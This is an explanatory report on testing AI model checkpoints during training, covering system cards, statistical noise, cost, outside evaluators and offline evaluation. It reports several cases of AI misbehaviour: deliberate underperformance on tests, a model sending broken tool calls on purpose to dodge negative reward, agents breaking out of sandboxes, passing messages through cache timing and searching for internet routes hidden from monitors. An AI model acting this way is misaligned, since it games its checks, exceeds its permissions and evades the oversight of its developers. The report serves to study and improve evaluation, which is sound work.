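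No public study appears to have tested combinations of repairs on the same checkpoint, so the overlap between format errors, missing conventions and mismatch is unknown for any real model. How quickly the gap changes is also unknown. If it moves by a point or two between neighbouring checkpoints, a developer could measure it a few times in a run and interpolate. But an estimate from the previous checkpoint may be out of date if the gap can jump as suddenly as the submission rate did in SkyRL's training run.

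## Published checkpoint evaluations, their cost and their limits

Frontier developers test checkpoints during training but publish little of the results. Anthropic has described its checkpoint tests in the most detail, but its system cards usually give one score per test rather than a series of scores across checkpoints.

### Snapshots in Anthropic's system cards

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, Anthropic began testing for catastrophic risks throughout training. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes six snapshots: an early one with minimal fine-tuning, two helpful-only versions, two release candidates and the final model. Anthropic generally ran every test on every snapshot, with and without extended thinking where possible, and prioritized the later snapshots because they were closer to the release.

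The team started early partly to find problems with the tests. Extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, was new, and the early snapshots gave the team time to adapt the evaluations to it. Testing a half-trained model can reveal that a token limit is too low or that a parser rejects the new reasoning block, even if the model's score is inaccurate.

Different snapshots were strongest in different domains, as was later the case with Claude Opus 4. The company reported the highest score from any variant to its leadership and board. The public card gives the final model's results unless otherwise noted, so outsiders can't tell how much scores differed between snapshots.

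Anthropic did not repeat its human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, on the final version of 3.7. Instead, it checked that the final model's automated scores fell within the range of the earlier snapshot that the participants had used. This was a sensible way to avoid repeating the trials, but it is only weak evidence that their results apply to the final model, because two checkpoints can score alike on automated tests and still differ in how well they work with a person over several hours.

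#### The highest score as an estimate of the ceiling

For Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several snapshots and on a helpful-only version. It published the highest score on each test as an estimate of the model's capability ceiling, and did the same for Claude Opus 5 a month later.

Taking the maximum can correct for faults that affect only some snapshots, such as frequent refusals or drift from the expected answer format. But if every snapshot misuses the same tool in the same scaffold, even the highest score is too low. Chance pushes the maximum up, as it does when an evaluator reports the best of several scaffolds. Overestimating is safer than underestimating when choosing safeguards, but it makes the published maximum a poor basis for comparing two models unless Anthropic tested the same number of snapshots of each.

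The maximum doesn't correct for faults in the test environment either. On one long virology task, Sonnet 5 scored 0.79, just below the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. Rate limits on outside databases left 3.33% of the trials without a service that would have helped. If all of those trials scored zero only because of the limits, the limits lowered the score by almost 0.03, more than the gap to the threshold. Anthropic attributes the lower score to the model skipping small steps that the grading rewards, and it applied the stronger safeguards anyway. For a model that doesn't have those safeguards yet, the same fault could determine whether they are applied.

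#### Helpful-only snapshots

Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, tended to refuse the human-run tests and the automated tests on known biological weapons. Anthropic therefore took several of those scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. (In a summary two pages earlier, it describes all the evaluations as run on the final snapshot. The later passage is more specific and probably the accurate one.)

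Experts who tried to plan attacks with the model's help also used the earlier snapshot. They found that it gave over-optimistic plans, revised them readily when challenged, and rarely produced a new idea. Anthropic cites weak ideas and poor calibration among its reasons for concluding that the model could not replace scarce experts in developing novel weapons. It also acknowledges that these flaws, though not unique to helpful-only versions, may be more pronounced in them. Removing refusals may therefore have made the model less capable, in which case the human tests understated the final model's idea generation and calibration, which were central to Anthropic's conclusion.

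### An early snapshot that did not finish

The Opus 5 card contains the clearest published example of an early snapshot failing a long agentic task. Anthropic asked models to autonomously plan and run a 24-hour, $10,000 campaign to design 30 proteins that bind to GDF-8, which regulates muscle growth, but not to the nearly identical GDF-11. The finished Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. An early snapshot of Opus 5 made two attempts at different effort settings, and got stuck checking its own work in both. One attempt ended with 17 unranked designs, after the model dropped the requirement to avoid GDF-11. The other delivered nothing, and the model was silent for the last eight hours.

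Anthropic used this result as evidence that Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Mythos 5, although Opus 5 matched or slightly beat it on the automated tests. The comparison rests on three runs, one of one model and two of the other, and one of the models was unfinished. Excessive checking is also close to what METR calls a tradeoff, a habit that hurts on some tasks and helps on others. A prompt line reserving the last six hours for writing up results might have recovered part of the loss. Anthropic saw the same habit elsewhere in its testing of Opus 5, so the early snapshot is probably not the whole explanation. But Anthropic also says that eliciting a model's full scientific usefulness is "challenging and error-prone" even for experienced researchers, and that applies to failed runs as much as to successful ones.

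Anthropic also ran its tests of automated AI research on an earlier snapshot of Opus 5, which it judged representative of the final model. It states that judgement in one sentence and gives no comparison of scores. The judgement matters less than the protein campaign, because Anthropic bases its conclusion about AI research mainly on its staff's daily use of the model and on measures of how fast its own research is moving.

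#### What the Opus 5 card reveals about scaffolds

Anthropic is more specific about the scaffold for ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can turn a known flaw in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, into a working attack. The benchmark has 41 flaws, and each attempt can earn up to 16 flags for partial progress. Anthropic used the scaffold supplied with the benchmark and raised the time limit for an attempt from 5 to 12 hours, so that a slow model would reach the 300-turn limit before running out of time. It also capped each tool call at 30 minutes to prevent hangs. It did not build a custom scaffold to improve the scores, so an attacker who built one might get further.

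The company ran the test in two ways. In one, the model made a single uninterrupted attempt. In the other, the scaffold told the model to keep trying whenever it stopped without a complete attack. Opus 5 averaged 9.62 flags without the reminders and 10.14 with them. This small difference directly measures what the finished model loses by giving up. Running both versions on a checkpoint would show whether the checkpoint loses more, without changing the tools or the parser.

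### Models that may not be trying

A model can also score low because it deliberately underperforms. *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi's review of that model's system card, quotes Anthropic's description of its check for this. Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of two partially trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a helpful-only snapshot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded each transcript for refusals, deliberate mistakes, unhelpfulness, and any sign that the model had considered them.

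This is one of the few published checks that explicitly covers partly trained snapshots. Its sensitivity is modest. If the four versions contributed equally, each supplied 250 transcripts, and behaviour occurring at the 1.7% rate OpenAI measured in its last exp-rl-cap checkpoint would appear in about four of them. The grader also depends on the model writing down its intentions or failing in a visibly odd way. Anthropic thinks a model would be unlikely to underperform like this without ever mentioning it, but thezvi doubts that developers can rely on that for long.

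OpenAI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model than GPT-6 Astra, are hard to interpret for the same reason. According to thezvi, the later model scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's high-level biology tests. Among outside testers, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found some gains and some losses. thezvi's best guess is that the model recognized that it was being tested and was less inclined to do well, whether or not it made a conscious choice. Differences in tasks, prompts and scaffolds could also explain the disagreement, and no published evidence shows which explanation is right. If testers can disagree about whether a finished model has improved or declined, a small drop in score between checkpoints is weak evidence that the model has lost a skill.

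The problem seems to be growing. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the models Anthropic released in November 2026 voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### AISI's two checkpoints

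AISI has published results for two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on the same test, a 32-step attack on a simulated network. The earlier checkpoint completed all the steps in 3 of 10 runs and the later one in 6 of 10. With so few runs, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Fisher's exact test gives a *p*-value of about 0.37 for the difference between 3 and 6 successes in 10 runs, far above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Suppose the two checkpoints were equally good and 9 of the 20 runs would have succeeded whichever checkpoint made them. If the runs were divided at random into two groups of ten, there would be 167,960 equally likely ways to place the 9 successes. In 105,840 of those, or 63%, the successes split 4–5 or 5–4. In the remaining 37%, the split is at least as uneven as 3–6. Taken alone, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to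 65%, and 6 in 10 with one from about 26% to 88%.

The later checkpoint may be better, but the completion counts can't establish that. If the true completion rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would have needed about 40 runs of each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Counting the steps reached in each run would give more information from the same 20 runs, because a run that stops at step 30 would count for more than one that stops at step 3.

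Completion rates also exaggerate small changes in per-step reliability. If each of the 32 steps succeeds independently with the same probability, a completion rate of 30% requires 96.3% reliability per step, and 60% requires 98.4%. That gain of about two points per step could come from better hacking, or equally from fewer malformed commands or quicker recovery from errors. Even a proven doubling of the completion rate would therefore not show whether the model had become more skilled or only better suited to the scaffold.

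#### Sampling error in larger tests

Larger tests are noisy too. If two checkpoints each attempt 100 tasks once and both succeed about half the time, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100), or about 7 points. The 95% margin is about 14 points either way, so a rise from 45% to 55% could be chance. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 770 tasks for each checkpoint.

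Giving both checkpoints the same tasks and comparing them task by task reduces the margin of error. Suppose the later checkpoint solves 15 tasks that the earlier one failed and fails 5 that the earlier one solved. The gain is 10 points, and the margin shrinks to about 8.5 points because the 80 tasks where they agree add almost no noise. Neighbouring checkpoints should agree on many tasks, so this method suits them particularly well.

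A developer with a fixed budget also has to decide how to spread runs across checkpoints. Running 100 tasks on each of ten checkpoints and fitting a straight line through the scores would estimate the total change to within about 10 points, if skill rose steadily. Splitting the same 1,000 runs evenly between the first and last checkpoints would estimate it to within about 6 points, but would miss anything that happened in between, such as the sudden fall in submitted answers in SkyRL's training run.

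A company that already has the tasks can test on very large samples. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for severe misaligned behaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model. The test measured a finished model's conduct, not its capability. A capability test of that size would measure the difference between two checkpoints with a margin of error of only about 0.6 points, but few developers would pay to run it on every checkpoint.

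### Cadence and cost

Anthropic's biology tests give an idea of how much computing it would take to test each checkpoint. In one test, the model predicts which altered virus shells will assemble correctly. It makes eight attempts under each of five sets of conditions, and each attempt can use up to two million tokens and 24 hours of tool time on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Testing one checkpoint can therefore take up to 80 million tokens and 960 processor-hours, and testing six can take up to 5,760 processor-hours, not counting the hardware that runs the model. ExploitBench involves 410 attempts of up to 12 hours each, or at most 4,920 hours in total.

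Computing power may be the smaller problem. The extended RL run for Olmo 3.1 Think used 224 processors for 21 days, or about 113,000 processor-hours. The tool time for the virus-shell test on one checkpoint would add less than 1% to that. Models and hardware differ, but a large developer could probably run such a test several times during a training run.

Spending more money shortens a test only so far, because running the attempts in parallel doesn't shorten the longest one. Afterwards, somebody has to score the results, look for broken tools and read transcripts. For its RNA-design test, Anthropic sends the outputs to an outside company, Dyno Therapeutics, for grading. The first RL run for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model lasted about five days. If its developers had started a 24-hour test at the halfway point, about another fifth of the run would have passed before the last attempt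 ended.

Tests with people are even slower. One exercise for Mythos 5.1 paired five biologists with specialists in using language models and gave them 16 hours, and independent experts then had to grade their plans. A developer can't repeat that at every checkpoint, so Anthropic used an earlier snapshot and argued that it was representative. Anthropic left out human tests for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, which it did not consider advances on its most capable model in this area.

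#### Results that arrive late

A developer can allow for the delay by setting the alarm lower. Suppose stronger safeguards are due when a checkpoint's true success rate reaches 50%, the rate rises by 10 points a week, and results take three days. The model will gain about 4 points before the results arrive. To have a 95% chance of catching a model that reaches 50% just as they arrive, a developer using a 100-task test also has to subtract about 8 points for random variation in the score. That puts the alarm at a measured score of about 37%, before any allowance for the elicitation gap, which can change during training. An alarm that low will often go off too early, but a larger or faster test would let the developer raise it.

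The most practical schedule probably combines a short automated test on every checkpoint with the long tests on a few. The short test should measure the share of valid calls, the share of runs that end normally, and the number of runs that hit a limit. All three take little compute, and a sudden change in any of them is a reason to inspect the checkpoint before trusting its score.

Cursor, which makes the code editor of the same name, works much faster. In March 2026 it described training its Composer model on real user interactions, testing each new checkpoint for regressions, and releasing it if the results were good. The cycle took about five hours, so the company could release several checkpoints a day. A test that used a 24-hour budget would finish after four newer checkpoints were ready.

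Cursor can work this way because it owns both the model and the production scaffold, and its users' work supplies the data. Its training software at first discarded attempts with invalid tool calls. Cursor found that Composer had learned to avoid a negative reward by sending a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. An evaluator might have mistaken these calls for a sign that the model was forgetting the format. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as bad examples.

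### Checkpoint tests by outsiders

Outside evaluators already test unreleased models. Anthropic gives them versions with and without harmlessness training, and AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. Apollo Research wants them to test intermediate checkpoints as well. Its main concern is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo argues that signs of scheming might appear partway through training but no longer be visible when the final model is tested. Testing the capabilities of intermediate checkpoints would require the same kind of access.

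Apollo describes two arrangements. In a client-run test, the evaluator sends the developer a fixed set of tests, and the developer runs them on its own checkpoints and returns the transcripts. In an evaluator-run test, the evaluator queries the checkpoints through an interface the developer provides. Apollo considers evaluator-run tests strictly more useful because the evaluator can follow up on what it finds, but thinks developers should try client-run tests right away.

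Direct access to the checkpoint matters even more for capability tests in a scaffold. A fixed set of tests comes with a fixed scaffold, written before the evaluator has seen how this checkpoint calls tools. If the checkpoint nests its arguments wrongly, the developer will return many failed runs, and the evaluator will have to send a corrected scaffold and wait again. With direct access, the evaluator could find the fault within an hour, add a translation layer and rerun the test.

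#### Secrecy and cost

The main objection is that outsiders could learn valuable secrets. Apollo distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk from those that fit into a few sentences. The reasoning that a checkpoint writes is valuable only in bulk, since a competitor would need a great deal of it to train another model. To protect it, Apollo suggests keeping the work on machines that the developer controls and limiting how much data can leave them. A training method or the source of a company's RL tasks fits into a few sentences, which an evaluator could remember despite any network controls. For these secrets, Apollo relies on confidentiality agreements, and points out that financial auditors and chip factories already handle their clients' secrets.

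Checkpoint tests mostly need the bulk kind, but an evaluator who adapts the scaffold also has to know the checkpoint's chat template and the tools it trained with. Those details are short, and they reveal something about the developer's RL environments. A developer could hide the template behind its own server, but the evaluator would then depend on the developer's parser and could not tell parser faults from model faults.

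Developers may also hesitate to run an outsider's code next to an unreleased model. Apollo's answer is to have coding agents scan the code first. A scan would probably catch obvious problems, but it can't predict what the model will do with the tools the code provides.

Apollo is optimistic about cost because testing during training need not delay the release. But the testing still takes hardware and staff time. Developers have to keep old checkpoints running on processors that could be training the next one, and someone has to answer the evaluators' questions in the middle of a run. Apollo also doubts that developers would recover the cost through free debugging, since they know their own systems better than any outsider could. It plans to offer these assessments itself, so it has an interest in their becoming standard.

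### What current frameworks ask for

Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models should run "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points that they set in advance, for example by time, training compute or stage of development. The full risk assessment should use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches both what malicious users could realistically do and the scaffolds and tools that people are likely to use with the model.

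The lighter evaluations don't have to meet that standard. The exemption keeps frequent testing affordable, but it covers the tests most likely to be run on half-trained models. A company could put a checkpoint into an unsuitable scaffold, record a low score and still comply. This is most harmful if the company uses the lighter evaluation to decide when the full one is due.

Anthropic addresses the Code and California's law in a single compliance document, and its Responsible Scaling Policy covers catastrophic risks. Anthropic writes that, under this policy, it evaluates multiple snapshots "in general" and bases its decision on the release candidate's capabilities and the trends leading up to it. This describes its normal practice but sets no schedule. The trends can also be misleading for the reasons described earlier, because a score can rise while the model is only learning the scaffold's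 format.

OpenAI likewise has two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the EU AI Act. Its older Preparedness Framework defines the company's own approach to severe risks, may use different definitions, and does not depend on the law's compute thresholds. Since October 2026, OpenAI has also required evidence that the environment is secure before it goes ahead with frontier training or evaluation. This evidence includes attacks on the environment by OpenAI's own most capable models, according to a company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

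### Testing without the internet

A production scaffold gives a model a shell, files and often web access. After agents in a July 2026 capability test broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused all runs in its research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each type of work separately. The company reports that the pause was very costly and delayed its research. Any test of a checkpoint in a coding scaffold needs code execution, so such a pause stops testing as well as training. OpenAI kept some larger RL runs on hold until August 28, by which time it had set stricter requirements for their environment.

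On September 20, a model in training escaped its closed environment by exploiting a misconfigured network service, and OpenAI paused frontier training again. It resumed training on October 1 and announced on October 23 that it would train frontier models without live internet access. Agents can still use browsers, desktop applications and coding environments, but in an "offline world" built from saved web pages. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation". OpenAI plans to keep the restriction until better safeguards justify wider access, but has not specified those safeguards. Anthropic has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

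A checkpoint tested in the same offline environment it was trained in should be well suited to it, so unfamiliar tools may lower its capability score only a little. But a malicious user would have the live internet and could let the model download software, look up a newly published flaw or query a database. Sonnet 5's blocked database requests are a small example of how a missing service can limit a model. An evaluator can reduce this effect by stocking the environment with the packages and documents the tasks need, although the selection gives the model a hint about what is useful. For tasks that depend on live services, the offline score is a minimum estimate of the model's capability.

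Production scaffolds also need connections unrelated to the task. They may check a user's login, send usage data or call a model on the company's servers. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after the summer OpenAI kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication, and that its red-teaming agents then found weaknesses in almost all of these services that gave them limited forms of internet access. Putting a checkpoint into an unmodified production scaffold may add similar openings, so an evaluator should replace each outside service with a local copy or remove it. Either change makes the test scaffold slightly different from the one users have.

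OpenAI's agents also escaped from virtual machines. They passed messages between isolated machines by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. The company has fixed or reported the flaws. It says its agents used hundreds of billions of tokens searching for a route to the internet and found none that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. Later checkpoints may be better at finding one, so a developer would have to repeat the search as training continues.

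Anthropic tested its models' tendency to break out directly, using more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. These are all finished models, and nobody appears to have published the same figure for checkpoints within one training run, although a developer would want it before giving a new checkpoint a shell. TechCentral.ie reports that complete isolation isn't yet feasible because some of OpenAI's monitoring and testing still needs outside connections.
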